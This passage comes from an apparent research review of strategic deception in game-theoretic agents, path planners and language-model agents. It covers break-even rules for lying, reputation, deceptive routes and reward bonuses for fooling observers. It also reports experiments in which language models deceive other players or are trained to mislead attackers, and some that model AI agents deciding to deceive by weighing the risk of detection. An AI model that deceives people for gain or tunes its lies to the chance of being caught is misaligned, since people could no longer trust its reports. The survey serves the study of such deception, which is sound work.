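Suppose that the first table is in use and the informed player knows it. If the informed player doesn't model its opponent, it plays Top, which has an average payoff of 2 against an opponent who picks columns at random. A level 0 opponent infers from this move which table is in use and plays Middle, so the informed player gets nothing. A level 1 informed player opens with Bottom instead. The opponent concludes that the second table is in use and plays Left, which gives the informed player 4.

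A level 2 opponent expects this trick, so it plays Right against Bottom and wins 2 a round. The level 1 player can't model such an opponent, so it attributes these moves to random error and keeps losing.

The players learn their payoffs only at the end, so the level 1 player has to rely on a pattern test, here a simpler version that compares how often the opponent makes each move with how often it should. The test shows that a level 0 opponent would hardly ever play Right so often. The level 1 player then switches to minimax and plays Top, because its worst result is 0, compared with −2 for Bottom. The opponent's best reply is Middle, and neither side wins anything. Top is also what the informed player would have chosen if it had never tried to deceive.

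### False alarms

The tests often flag innocent senders. At a setting of 0.3, only the middle 40% of simulated values pass, so a random sender has roughly a 60% chance of failing any one check. The receiver checks after every round. In the simulations, the chance of a false alarm during the game was below one half at the loosest settings and close to one at the strictest.

Even the loosest settings lowered the receiver's average earnings with a random sender from 0.5 to about 0.4 per round. The best settings raised its earnings against the deceiver with the lower threshold by about 0.1 per round. On those figures, the tests are worth using only if such deceivers are at least as common as random senders, unless the threat keeps some deceivers away. An unexpectedly generous sender can also trigger the reward test, although a designer could switch that off.

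A target can also become too suspicious by reasoning too deeply. In *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia*, Alon, Schulz and colleagues (2024) give the example of a friend who doesn't wave back at you in the street. She probably didn't see you. But you might conclude that she saw you and chose to ignore you, or even that she followed you there in order to ignore you. Each explanation assumes that she took one more step of reasoning about you than the one before.

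In a simulated ultimatum game, a level 2 receiver is right to be suspicious of a level 1 sender. It recognises that the sender is only pretending to be random, and if it would accept low offers, it pretends to be harder to please to get better ones. When the sender really is random, the level 2 receiver takes five rounds on average to conclude that, compared with two for a level 0 receiver.

The level 2 receiver does worst against simple threshold senders, which raise their offers only after a refusal. These senders tend to open by offering nothing. A level 1 sender pretending to be random would open higher, so the receiver concludes that the sender really is random. Bargaining with a random sender is pointless, so the receiver accepts most offers, and the sender has no reason to raise them. A single refusal would have begun to reveal the mistake, but the receiver's belief gives it no reason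 to refuse.

Alon and colleagues suggest that paranoia may come from applying too much strategic reasoning to innocent behaviour, rather than from weak theory of mind. In their simulations, suspicion also depended on the receiver thinking the behaviour was deliberate. When they made all the non-random players much noisier, the level 2 receiver attributed a random sender's odd offers to harmless noise. They have tested this theory only on simulated agents, and it fits paranoia imperfectly, because the receiver that does worst ends up resigned instead of hostile. Another possible explanation, based on the ℵ-IPOMDP, is that a paranoid person reasons no more deeply than anyone else but has an alarm that goes off too easily.

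### Credibility as an investment

Retaliation and the loss of the target's trust both punish a deceiver within one relationship. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models someone who must decide whether to trust a person whose motives are uncertain. People become credible by repeatedly giving accurate and valuable information, so even a person with hostile motives may have a reason to be honest for a while. The theory also describes when a person benefits from exploiting that reputation.

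In a hypothetical example, an adviser secretly profits from her client's mistakes. The client follows her advice until he discovers a lie, and he always discovers it afterwards. In nine months out of ten, misleading him is worth 1 to her. In the tenth, he has a big decision to make, and misleading him is worth 10. She values income next month at 90% of the same income this month.

If she saves her one lie for a big month, the value V of her credibility at the start of any month is

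V = 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 0.9 × V, so V ≈ 5.3

In an ordinary month, lying would earn her 1 but destroy credibility worth 0.9 × 5.3, or about 4.7, from next month on, so she tells the truth. In a big month she lies, because the lie earns 10 and destroys the same 4.7. In the break-even rule, her probability of being found out is 1, and L is the value of the credibility she destroys minus what the lie earns. L is about 3.7 in an ordinary month and about −5.3, a net gain, in a big one.

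If every month were worth 1, she would lie immediately, because waiting would only delay the same gain. A monthly fee, paid for as long as the client trusts her, could keep her honest. Losing all future fees would cost her nine times the monthly fee in today's terms, so a fee of just over 0.11 would outweigh the gain of 1 from lying and keep her honest indefinitely. This fits Sobel's conclusion that long-term arrangements can work without binding contracts. The fee stops working if both know when the arrangement will end, because in the last month she has no future fees to lose.

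The client learns nothing about whether she is hostile from her honesty in ordinary months, because hostile and sincere advisers both tell the truth then. If half of all advisers are like her and the other half are sincere, he should still think there is a 50% chance that she is hostile after a year of ordinary months. He can find out only from what she does in a big month. Many receivers in the twenty-period experiment in Paris missed this and kept trusting senders who had been honest only while little was at stake.

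A deceiver can also try to escape her reputation by finding new targets, but this fails if they know her history. Fudenberg, Gao and Pei (2022), in *A reputation for honesty*, study a patient player who faces a series of short-lived opponents and announces each time what he intends to do. He builds a reputation for keeping his word rather than for taking any particular action. But house sellers rarely tell each other about buyers, so a buyer who has fooled twenty of them may have no reputation with the next.

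### When lying itself is costly

Some costs of lying arise even if the target never finds out. Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, adds such a cost to the model of the biased adviser, who wants the president to spend b more than the right level, t. She now has to name a number, and she pays more the further it is from t:

adviser's loss: (y − t − b)² + k × (claim − t)²

The variable y is the amount the president spends, and k is the strength of the lying cost. With b at 0.1 and no lying cost, the adviser could convey only "low" or "high".

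Suppose that k is 1. Over most of the range, she exaggerates by 0.1 and the president subtracts 0.1. If she claimed another 0.01, the president would spend 0.01 more, which is worth about 2b × 0.01 to her. Her lying cost would rise by about 2k × 0.01 times her present exaggeration. Her exaggeration settles where the two are equal, at b/k, which is 0.1.

This exaggeration hurts her and fools no one, but she can't stop. If the right level is 0.4 and she says 0.4, the president will assume she is exaggerating as usual and spend only about 0.3.

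Near the top of the scale, the adviser runs out of room to exaggerate, so the president can no longer work out the right level from her claim. She claims the maximum of 1 whenever the right level is above about 0.86, and he then spends 0.93, which is too much if the right level is 0.87 and too little if it is 0.99. Below 0.86 he always spends the right amount. His average loss is about 0.0002, compared with 0.031 when lying carried no penalty. The adviser's average loss also falls, from 0.041 to about 0.019, even counting the penalty for lying. She would therefore choose to face such a penalty if she could, whether from her conscience or an auditor.

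Kartik proves that when the scale has a maximum, no lying cost of this kind, however high, produces complete honesty. The exaggeration and the group claiming the maximum both shrink towards zero as k grows. As k falls towards zero, nearly everyone claims the maximum, and the president learns only as much as he could from cheap talk.

The cost of deceiving can come from random audits with penalties, from the work of falsifying evidence, or from a dislike of lying. Gullible listeners can have a similar effect. If some presidents would take the adviser's number literally, a large exaggeration would make them spend more than even she wants. A one in five chance of meeting such a president is equivalent to a k of 0.25, except that the cost is then lowest when she claims the level she wants rather than the true level.

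Experiments suggest that many people dislike lying. *Deception* (Gneezy, 2005) popularized a game in which a sender knows what two options would pay each player and tells a receiver, truthfully or not, which one is better for the receiver. The receiver then chooses without seeing the payoffs. Senders lied more often when they stood to gain more, and less often when the lie would cost the receiver more. A sender who cared only about their own payoff would ignore the receiver's loss, so c in the break-even rule seems to rise with the harm to the receiver.

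Later experiments also found less dishonesty than self-interest predicts. According to *The moral cost of lying* (2020), a large minority of people cheat as much as they can, but most don't, and many lie only a little. Partial lying is consistent with a cost that grows with the size of the lie, as Kartik's does. If the cost were the same for every lie, anyone who lied might as well tell the most profitable one. The form of the message also matters. In *The aversion to lying* (2009), people lied least when they could write their messages in their own words.

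People differ widely in their aversion to lying, c, so a target can't count on meeting someone with a strong one. An IPOMDP planner has no such aversion unless its designer includes it in the reward function.

### Deceivers who misjudge the risk

The break-even rule determines when deception is worthwhile, but a deceiver acts on her own estimate of the probability of detection, which may be wrong. In *Epistemic Traps*, Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) model an agent that chooses repeatedly between honesty and deception. In their example, the payoff is 10 for honesty, 100 for successful deception and −100 for getting caught. G is therefore 90, L is 110 and c is 0, so deception has the higher expected payoff only if the probability of getting caught is below 90/200, or 45%.

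The agent knows these payoffs but not the probability of getting caught, and its estimate of that probability must stay within a fixed range. When it deceives, it sees how often it gets caught and moves its estimate to the value in that range closest to the true probability. Suppose the true probability is 60%, so that deception loses 20 on average and honesty would earn 30 more.

| Values the agent can believe | What it does in the long run |
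|---|---|
| 0% to 10% | Deceives every time |
| 10% to 60% | Can settle on honesty, but may still be tempted to deceive |
| 90% to 100% | Stays honest |

The agent in the top row settles on 10%, the highest estimate it can hold, and expects to earn 80 from every deception. More failures don't change its mind, just as more rounds couldn't correct the receiver in the ultimatum game. The agent in the middle row would learn from its failures and stop. But while it is honest it learns nothing about the risk, so nothing corrects it if it becomes optimistic again. The agent in the bottom row would stay honest even if nobody were checking, and would then miss out on 90 each time.

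Xu and colleagues tested the model on six language models, each instructed to take an overconfident, mixed or pessimistic view of the risk of getting caught. The overconfident ones deceived nearly every time, even when they were almost certain to get caught, and the pessimistic ones almost never did, even when there was no risk. Those with mixed views deceived less as the true risk rose, but often didn't stop completely once it passed 45%. The experiment shows that language models can keep acting on a stated view of the risk despite contrary evidence. Because the instructions supplied those views, it reveals little about what the models believe without such instructions.

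Xu and colleagues conclude that raising the real chance of detection isn't enough to make an agent honest if it can't update its beliefs to match. That is right for the overconfident agent, but in their model a larger penalty could still deter it, because it does understand the penalty. If the penalty for getting caught were more than 800 instead of 100, the break-even probability would fall below 10%. Even an agent that could never believe the risk was above 10% would then stop deceiving after it had seen enough failures.

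## Earlier methods for planning deception among agents

The house buyer misleads the seller only because it gets her a better price. Her motive depends on her behaviour affecting the seller's belief, and through it the seller's decision and her payoff. Other researchers have built planners that deceive without modelling all of these steps. Some leave out the target's beliefs, and others leave out how the target acts on them.

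The methods differ in four ways: whether the designer tells the agent to deceive or deception follows from some other reward, how the planner models the observer, whether the observer's response changes the deceiver's payoff, and whether the planner can determine that deception isn't worthwhile.

### Hidden and invented letters

Some of the first work on lying between programs came from research on automated bargaining. In *Negotiation and Task Sharing Among Autonomous Agents in Cooperative Domains*, Zlotkin and Rosenschein (1989) considered agents that divide a set of tasks among themselves and may lie by hiding some of them. *The case of the lying postman* shows that an agent can benefit from hiding letters when the tasks are deliveries.

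Suppose two postmen, Carol and Dan, start from a post office on a circular road 8 km long. Carol has one letter for a house 1 km away clockwise and another for a house 3 km away anticlockwise. Dan has a letter for a house on the far side, 4 km away. Working alone, each would walk 8 km, but one of them could deliver all three letters in a single trip round the circle. If both are honest, they toss a coin to decide who makes the trip, and each walks 4 km on average.

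Now suppose Carol hides the letter for the nearest house. Her trip then seems to be only 6 km, so nobody can expect her to agree to walk 8 km. The only deal left is for Dan to take all the letters he knows about, which doesn't lengthen his trip because he was going to walk 8 km anyway. Carol delivers the hidden letter herself and walks 2 km.

Carol can also gain by inventing a letter. Suppose she and Dan, the other postman, each have letters for two houses, one 1 km to the east and the other 2 km to the west. If they are honest, they toss a coin for the shorter trip and walk 3 km each on average. Now suppose Carol claims to have another letter for a house 3 km beyond the eastern one. Dan won't take the eastern side, because he would have to walk 8 km when he could deliver all his own letters in 6. Carol therefore gets the eastern side and walks only 2 km, to the first house and back.

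Both lies are fairly safe because Dan never sees the hidden letter, and the invented letter belongs to the part of the round that Carol has taken on.

A different bargaining rule removes Carol's gain from hiding or inventing a letter. The postmen put all the declared letters in one bag and draw lots for who delivers it, with odds that maximize the product of their expected savings. When Carol hides a letter, she seems to save 6 − 8p km and Dan saves 8p km, where p is her chance of getting the bag. The product is largest when p is 3/8. When she invents a letter, the same method sets p at 3/4.

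| Carol's average walk | Honest | Lies, and they divide the letters | Lies, and they draw lots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden letter | 4 km | 2 km | 4.25 km |
| Invented letter | 3 km | 2 km | 4.5 km |

Drawing lots also makes inventing the letter risky, because one time in four Dan gets the bag and can see that a letter is missing. But the rule doesn't make honesty the best policy for every kind of task.

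Zlotkin and Rosenschein (1991), in *Incomplete Information and Deception in Multi-Agent Negotiation*, studied a world of blocks instead of deliveries. They found that lying can be beneficial there too in some scenarios, and examined how this depends on whether the agents can cooperate, must compromise, or are in conflict.

Like the house buyer, Carol decides for herself when to lie. She lies to save herself a walk, and she can work out when a lie would make the walk longer. But she doesn't need to model Dan's beliefs, because he accepts whatever she declares and the bargaining rule then fixes his response. The method works only as long as Dan doesn't wonder whether she has emptied her bag.

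### Hiding a destination

Research on deceptive paths models the observer's beliefs in detail but usually doesn't let the observer act on them. A typical example is a van carrying cash, whose route is planned to hide its destination from onlookers.

Masters and Sardina set out the standard version in 2017. As *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning* describes it, their observer watches the agent move and assigns a probability to each possible destination. The observer is naive and doesn't expect deception. It judges each destination by how far out of its way the agent would have gone if it were heading there. A common form of the rule is

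probability of a goal ∝ prior probability × e^(−detour)

detour = steps taken so far + shortest distance still to go − shortest distance from the start

A step is deceptive if it leaves some false goal at least as likely as the true one. The last deceptive point is the last place on the path where this holds. The IPOMDP definition of deception uses the same ranking.

Suppose an agent on an open grid can move up, down, left or right. Its true goal is 3 columns to the right and 6 rows up, and a decoy is 3 columns to the left and 6 rows up, so both are 9 steps away. The observer starts out thinking the two are equally likely to be the goal.

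| Route | Length | Steps before the last deceptive point | Lowest belief in the true goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, then up | 9 | 0 | 50% |
| Up, then right | 9 | 6 | 50% |
| To the decoy, then right | 15 | 12 | 0.2% |

If the agent goes right first, a single step raises the observer's belief in the true goal to 88%, because an agent heading for the decoy would already have made a detour of 2 steps. If it goes up first, the two goals remain equally likely to the observer for six steps, so the agent hides its destination without lengthening its path. Visiting the decoy first adds six steps and makes the observer almost certain for part of the way that the decoy is the goal.

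On the second and third routes, the last deceptive point is 3 steps from the true goal. No route can have a last deceptive point closer than that, because the goals are 6 steps apart and any square less than 3 steps from the true goal is more than 3 steps from the decoy. Masters and Sardina showed that there is a radius like this around the goal, within which the agent should stop trying to deceive and go straight to the goal.

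The third route also shows how naive this observer is. The number of steps taken so far is the same for every goal, so it cancels out, and the probabilities depend only on the agent's current position. The observer therefore still gives the decoy a higher probability than the real goal just after the agent has reached the decoy and walked away, when a person would probably rule it out.

*Deceptive Reinforcement Learning* tested two of its own planners on 69 people who weren't naive. These participants identified the agent's true destination less reliably when it used the planners than when it was honest, although the destination became clearer the longer they watched.

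### Choosing how much to exaggerate

Savas, Verginis and Topcu (2021), in *Deceptive Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, extended path deception to settings where travel times and the results of actions are uncertain. Their observer uses a similar rule, with an added parameter for how efficient it expects the agent to be. If it expects high efficiency, it treats a small detour as strong evidence against a goal, but if it expects the agent to wander, it learns almost nothing from the agent's movements. Savas and colleagues contrast their work with game-theoretic methods such as Wagner and Arkin's 2011 work on deceptive robots, which covers single-stage games.

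The agent must reach its true goal with the highest possible probability. Among the ways of doing so, it picks the one with the lowest total deception cost. To exaggerate, it pays for each step

1 + probability of the true goal − probability of the likeliest decoy

The penalty for a step is 1 when the observer considers the true goal and the decoy equally likely, nearly 2 when the observer is sure of the true goal, and nearly 0 when the observer is sure of the decoy. To be ambiguous instead, the agent minimizes a penalty for any differences between the probabilities the observer assigns to the goals. Linear programming finds the best plan for the whole trip in both cases.

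Under the simple recognition rule, going up and then right on the grid above has a total penalty of about 10.7. A 15-step route that passes directly beside the decoy has a penalty of only about 6.3, because most of its steps add almost nothing to the total. The agent therefore walks six extra steps to make the observer more wrong.

If the observer expects random movement, both goals stay equally likely wherever the agent goes. Every step then has a cost of 1, so the lowest-cost plan is the shortest path. Savas and colleagues likewise found in simulations that the agent stopped deceiving an observer who expected little efficiency. A tight deadline can also stop the agent from deceiving. On a map of Manhattan with real traffic speeds, an agent that needed an 80% chance of arriving within 30 minutes took a shortest path, but with 40 minutes it headed towards the decoy first.

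The planned routes fooled both people and the model. In a study with 320 participants, the planned route produced wrong guesses ten times as often as the shortest path, and twice as often as an earlier method that improves a route through small changes. A second study, with 240 participants and four possible goals, included a rule of first visiting the decoy nearest the true goal. That decoy happened to lie on the way to the goal, so the rule produced the same route an honest agent would take, and the planned route was much more deceptive.

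These planners can detect when they are unable to mislead the observer, but not when misleading it would be pointless. Their objective depends on what the observer believes, whether or not the observer can act on those beliefs. In the house sale example, the agent would shrug at the kitchen even if the seller were an executor who had to sell at a fixed price.

### Estimating the chance of being believed

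*Modelling Deception Using Theory of Mind in Multi-Agent Systems* (Sarkadi, Panisson and colleagues, 2019) deals with conversation instead of movement. A deceiver called Donald wants an interrogator called Ivan to reach a false conclusion. Donald has a model of what Ivan believes and how he reasons. Before answering a question, Donald tests each possible answer on this model and looks for one that would lead Ivan to that conclusion.

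For example, suppose Donald is selling a car that has had four owners. Ivan believes that any car with only one previous owner is reliable, and asks how many this one has had. The model shows Donald that "one" would work if Ivan believed it. He then estimates his chance of success:

chance of success = Ivan's trust × Donald's skill at reading it × Donald's confidence in his model of Ivan

In Sarkadi and colleagues' example, this is 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 26%. A "cautious" Donald lies only if the chance is at least 75%, so he tells the truth. A "reckless" one needs only 25%, so he lies.

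Donald can therefore decide against deception, but his thresholds ignore what is at stake. A seller with a fixed threshold would take the same risk of failure over a bicycle as over a house. If only the gain from a successful lie and the loss from a failed one matter, the break-even rule in the previous section makes a 75% threshold right when the loss is three times the gain, and a 25% threshold right when the loss is a third of the gain.

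The model also produces accidental deception. A sceptical Ivan believes an answer only if his trust is at least 75%, and otherwise believes the opposite. When the cautious Donald truthfully says that the car has had several owners, Ivan concludes that it has had one and is reliable, which is what Donald wanted him to think. When the reckless Donald lies and says "one", Ivan concludes that it has had several, so the lie fails.

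If Donald foresaw this, he could deceive Ivan on purpose by telling the truth. Sarkadi and colleagues point out that he would need a higher order of theory of mind than their model gives him. Donald also has no payoffs to compare. The definition of deception includes an ulterior goal, but the program contains only the belief he wants Ivan to hold.

### A bonus for hiding one's role

In *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games*, Aitchison, Benke and Sweetser (2022) trained agents in a game similar to Werewolf or Among Us. In the main version, four blue soldiers try to rescue a general, one red soldier tries to find and kill him, and one green soldier cuts down trees. The red player can see who is on which team, but the blue players can't.

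Whether red's behaviour reveals its role depends on what the others know. If red shoots towards the general, its role is obvious to a blue player who sees the shot and realises that red knows where the general is, but the shot may reveal little to one who doesn't realise this. Each agent therefore learns to predict what the others believe about its role and what they would expect it to do in each role.

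The researchers use these predictions to give red a bonus for every action:

bonus = −log(ρ)

ρ = probability of the action for red's true role ÷ probability of the action averaged over all roles

The average weights each role by the probability the observer currently assigns to it, so ρ is the Bayes factor, the number by which the observer multiplies its belief that the player is red.

Suppose a blue player thinks there is a 20% chance that a soldier is red. The soldier walks towards a tree, which a red player would do 10% of the time and anyone else 50% of the time. The average probability is 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.42, so ρ is 0.1 / 0.42, or about 0.24. The belief that the soldier is red falls to about 5%, and the soldier gets a bonus of 1.4. If the soldier does something that red players do 50% of the time and others only 5%, the belief rises to 71% and the soldier loses 1.3. If the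 blue player is already certain that the soldier is red, ρ is 1 and the bonus is zero, so the soldier gains nothing by continuing to pretend.

Over a game, these bonuses add up to the logarithm of the ratio of the observer's first belief in the truth to its last. The bonus therefore rewards the total fall in that belief, however red brings it about. Red can earn a positive bonus on average only if the observer's predictions of how red players behave are wrong. This is the logarithmic version of the limit on misleading a well-informed target.

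Aitchison and colleagues trained four groups of agents with the bonus and four without. The bonus was worth about a quarter of red's reward.

| | Without the bonus | With the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Average probability blue gave to players' true roles | 0.707 | 0.617 |
| Red's average score, from −10 to 10 | −8.71 | −7.21 |

A blue player who ignored the game and only counted the players on each team would have averaged 0.659. Blue players facing a deceptive red therefore seem to have done worse than if they had ignored the game, although the margin of error (±0.08) is too wide to confirm this. Red still lost most of its games. Its higher score appeared only at the end of training, and blue eventually learned to win about as reliably as before.

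Without the bonus, red didn't learn to deceive. Aitchison and colleagues suggest that deception was either worth less in this game than they had expected or too hard to discover. The green player, which never received a bonus, became more deceptive during training. The researchers suspect that red had begun to imitate green, which made blue hostile to any player that looked green.

A designer may have to reward one agent directly for deception, while another in the same game learns to deceive just to survive. These agents have no planner that reasons about how others' beliefs could lead to a later payoff, so they must find a useful deception by chance before they can repeat it. The bonus for deception helps them find one sooner, but it also rewards red for fooling players who pose no threat.

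### Messages as actions

An IPOMDP can already represent deception through behaviour, such as the buyer's shrug. Gmytrasiewicz and Adhikari (2019) added messages to the framework in *Optimal Sequential Planning for Communicative Actions*, and Gmytrasiewicz gave a longer account in 2020. In their communicative IPOMDP, an agent chooses a message along with each physical action and receives messages along with its observations. A message is a probability distribution over anything the agent might have beliefs about, such as "70% chance of rain" or "I am probably not going to buy". Silence also counts as a message and can be informative.

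Sending a message doesn't change the physical world, so it affects the sender's later rewards only by changing what the listener believes and therefore does. The planner calculates a message's value in the same way as any other action's, subtracting any penalty for sending it. The message doesn't have to match what the sender believes, so the agent is honest when an honest message has the highest value.

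The listener knows this, so it has to work out how far to trust the speaker. It models the speaker as an agent with interests of its own and asks how likely each possible speaker would be to send this message:

probability of a message and action ∝ e^(λ × their value to the speaker)

When λ is zero the speaker chooses at random, and as λ grows it comes closer to always choosing what is best for itself.

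Gmytrasiewicz gives the example of a friend, Joe, who says that it is cold outside when you expected a mild day. Suppose you had thought there was a 10% chance of cold weather, and a 20% chance that Joe was in the mood for a prank. A sincere Joe reports the weather correctly, and a prankster always says the opposite. There are two ways he could have come to say "cold":

- He is sincere and it is cold: 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08
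- He is joking and it is mild: 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18

The chance that it is cold rises only to about 31%, and the chance that Joe is joking rises to 69%. His one sentence changes your beliefs about both the weather and Joe. A fuller calculation would also allow for mistakes, since his weather app might be set to the wrong city.

As in any IPOMDP, your model of Joe contains his model of you, and so on down to a level −1 agent, which takes messages literally. Gmytrasiewicz suggests that this agent might average its own belief with the message. If it gave them equal weight, Joe's message "cold" would raise its probability of "cold" from 10% to 55%. The agent could learn from experience how much weight to give to messages, but he doesn't give the details.

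Gmytrasiewicz argues that agents can protect themselves from liars by reasoning at a higher level or planning further ahead. For example, Joe may enjoy tricking you into wearing a winter coat on a warm day, but if he expects you to retaliate and never believe him again, the joke may not be worth it. The 2020 paper doesn't test this defence, because its worked example is a cooperative version of the tiger game. Gmytrasiewicz left a detailed study of deception to later work.

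### An observer who learns

The two approaches look less distinct in recent work on path planning. *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the fixed observer with a neural network. On each of 400 trips, the network receives roughly the first half of the agent's route and predicts which of five places the agent is heading for. It is then given the correct answer and updates. The agent receives the network's prediction after each trip and can adjust too.

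An older planner designed to be ambiguous did well at first, but it kept using much the same route, and the observer learned to recognise it. An agent that adjusted after every trip could in principle deceive the observer for longer, but it was always responding to the observer as it had been before its latest update. Every two trips, Cao and colleagues' own planner also adjusts the policy it starts from, taking the observer's learning into account. It kept the observer's belief in the true goal lower than any other method did, but its routes were slightly longer.

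This planner responds to how its target learns, which earlier path planners could not do. But its designers still tell it to deceive. On reaching the goal, it receives an extra reward of

(1 − observer's probability for the true goal) × value of the goal

together with a further incentive to keep the observer equally unsure about all five places.

In a second test, a pirate headed for the place the observer thought was the agent's most likely destination and tried to catch the agent on the way. As the observer gained experience, the pirate caught every kind of agent more often, but the rate rose most slowly for the new planner. Deceiving the observer therefore protected the agent. However, Cao and colleagues reused the agents and observers from the earlier trips and kept them fixed, so the agents had not learned their routes by trying to avoid pirates.

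The difference matters because the reward depends on how strongly the observer believes in the true goal, while the pirate's destination depends only on which goal ranks first. Lowering that belief from 90% to 60% earns the agent an extra 30% of the goal's value, but the pirate still goes to the same place. An agent that planned by predicting the pirate's decision would not take a longer route for such a change, and would take the shortest route if there were no pirates.

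*Receding Horizon Multi-Agent Deceptive Path Planner* (Fang, Sadler and Blum, 2026) still assumes a passive observer who expects the agent to take the best path. The planner looks only a few steps ahead, so it can adapt quickly when the surroundings change. The user sets how much weight to give to deception, and can change it during the trip, so in effect the user decides whether deception is worthwhile.

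The mathematics doesn't require path planners to work this way. Ornik and Topcu had already proposed rewards that depend on what the observer believes, such as one the agent receives only if the observer thinks the agent is somewhere else. A designer could work out such a reward from what a pirate would do. In practice, according to *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning*, designers typically combine the ordinary reward with a measure of deception and choose the weights themselves. An IPOMDP's designer could also add a reward for fooling the target. The main difference is therefore whether the planner calculates the value of a false belief or the designer sets it in advance.

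Setting the value of deception in advance makes it practical to plan for larger problems. Savas and colleagues could plan across Manhattan, and Cao and colleagues used grids with 10,000 squares, whereas the computation an IPOMDP requires grows so fast with each level that its examples are mostly small games. A fixed value is also a reasonable shortcut if the designer is sure that being recognised would be dangerous. It works badly when the danger varies, because the agent will deceive when it gains nothing by it, or deceive too little when a great deal depends on it.

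| Method | Where deception comes from | Model of the observer | Does the observer's response affect the payoff? | Can the planner decide against deception? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zlotkin and Rosenschein | Follows from wanting less work | Believes whatever the agent declares | Yes, through the deal | Yes, by comparing deals |
| Masters and Sardina | Set by the designer | Fixed rule based on detours | No | Only near the goal, where it can't mislead |
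| Savas and colleagues | Set by the designer | Fixed rule with an expected level of efficiency | No | Only if it can't mislead or has no time |
| Sarkadi and colleagues | Designer specifies a false belief to create | Logical beliefs and a level of trust | No payoffs in the model | Yes, below a fixed chance of success |
| Aitchison and colleagues | Bonus added to the game's reward | Learned predictions of what others think | Yes in the game, but not in the bonus | If the game's reward outweighs the bonus |
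| Cao and colleagues | Bonus added to the travel reward | Neural network that learns after each trip | Only in the pirate test | If the detour costs more than the bonus |
| Fang and colleagues | Weight set by the user | Passive, expects the best path | No | The user decides |
| IPOMDP agents, with or without messages | Follows from the agent's own reward | Nested model that updates by Bayes' rule | Yes | Yes, by comparing expected rewards |

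## Deception for gain in language-model agents

The buyer in the fruit shop misleads the seller because her planner predicts what the seller will think and works out what that is worth to her. Anyone can confirm this by reading the program. A language model, which learns from enormous amounts of human text and usually from further training with rewards, contains no such calculation that can be read this way. Language models do mislead people and each other in experiments. It is much harder to tell whether they do so because they predict how a target's beliefs will change and gain from the change. Several experiments show part of this, but none shows all of it in an agent that nobody told to deceive.

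### What the evidence would have to show

The house buyer has no motive to mislead the seller if the seller's belief can't change, if that belief doesn't affect the price, or if the buyer doesn't care about the price. This gives three tests of whether a language model deceives for the same reason. It should deceive more when it gains more by doing so, and less when the target already knows the truth. Its deception should also depend on what it predicts the target believes, so better predictions should lead to more successful lies.

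Producing a profitable lie isn't enough to make an agent deceptive. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, imagines a machine that flips one coin to decide whether to trade on insider information and another to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time the machine trades and hides it, which looks like deceit, but the result of the second flip doesn't depend on whether the machine traded or on what anyone will believe.

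Shkolnikov suggests testing whether an agent lies for gain by comparing how often it denies an illegal trade it made with how often it confesses to one it didn't make. Only the denial protects any money. An agent that is merely inaccurate might make both false statements equally often, whereas one that lies for gain should mostly make false denials.

If a prompt tells a model to deceive, the motive comes from the prompt, so the experiment measures how well the model can deceive, not whether it would choose to. Similarly, someone who reads out a misleading script may deceive the audience, but the scriptwriter had the idea.

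### Deception on request

Curvo (2025), in *The Traitors*, had language models play a party game. Three of the ten players are traitors and know each other's roles. The other seven, the faithful, know only how many traitors there are. Each night the traitors remove a faithful player, and each day everyone talks and then votes somebody out. The traitors win once they equal the faithful in number. Curvo prompted the traitors to deceive the others and avoid detection.

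Curvo ran ten games with each of three models released in 2024. With GPT-4o, 93% of traitors survived to the end, compared with 33% for both GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3. But every player in a game was the same model, so GPT-4o may be good at deceiving, easy to deceive, or both. Its faithful players voted for a traitor only 10% of the time. In the first vote, a faithful player chooses among eight others, three of whom are traitors, so a random guess would be right 37.5% of the time. Something in the discussion seems to have misled them. They also agreed with each other less than the faithful players in the other models' games did, which made it easier for three traitors voting together to outvote them.

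Curvo suggests that the ability to deceive may grow faster than the ability to detect deception, but ten games per model is little evidence for that. The payoffs never varied, and the traitors were following instructions, so the games can't show why a model would deceive.

### Training a defender to mislead

*Playing Along* (Xiao, Patil and colleagues, 2026) tested the link between predicting beliefs and deceiving much more directly. In its task, an attacker wants private information and a defender protects it by giving false answers. Suppose Diana works on the Escalation team, in the Support department of the Operations division. The attacker may already know that she is in Operations, but the defender isn't told what the attacker knows. If the defender puts her in another division, an attacker who knows the right one notices the contradiction and trusts the defender less. Once trust reaches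 zero, the attacker leaves. The defender wins if the attacker leaves satisfied with a wrong answer and has learned nothing true.

A defender that simply gave wrong answers fooled nearly every attacker with no prior knowledge, but only 4% of those with some. Fooling an attacker who already knows something requires some idea of what that attacker believes.

The researchers trained Qwen3-14B, a small open model from 2025, with one reward for fooling the attacker and another for correctly identifying what the attacker knew at the start. They tried each reward separately and both together.

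| Qwen3-14B defender | Fooled attackers with prior knowledge | Fooled attackers overall | Identified prior knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 13% | 36% | 36% |
| Rewarded for fooling | 34% | 47% | 49% |
| Rewarded for identifying prior knowledge | 41% | 44% | 53% |
| Rewarded for both | 42% | 51% | 59% |

Xiao and colleagues found that rewarding either successful deception or belief prediction also improved the other. They found the same pattern with a second model, Ministral-3-14B, and when they removed all strategic advice from the prompt.

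The trained defenders also held longer conversations, so some other change might have improved both skills. To check, the researchers added the attacker's prior knowledge to an untrained defender's prompt. Its success against attackers with prior knowledge rose from 17% to 59%. The same addition to the prompt of Gemini 3 Pro, a larger model from late 2025, raised its success across all attackers from 59% to 99%.

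This is the best evidence that knowing a target's beliefs makes a language model's deception work better. It is much weaker evidence about motive, because the defender's prompt told it to mislead. The defender might also use "the attacker knows she is in Operations" only to limit which lies it tells, without following the attacker's reasoning any further. Success also depended on more than accurate predictions. Against attackers whose prompt warned them about such tactics, the defender rewarded for fooling and the one rewarded for prediction identified prior knowledge about equally often (53% and 52%), but the first fooled 41% of the attackers with prior knowledge and the second fooled 29%.

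Without training or extra information, Gemini 3 Pro fooled 34% of attackers with prior knowledge, and GPT-5.4, from March 2026, fooled 27%. Newer models have replaced both, so these figures don't show what the best models can do now.

### Lies selected by their reward

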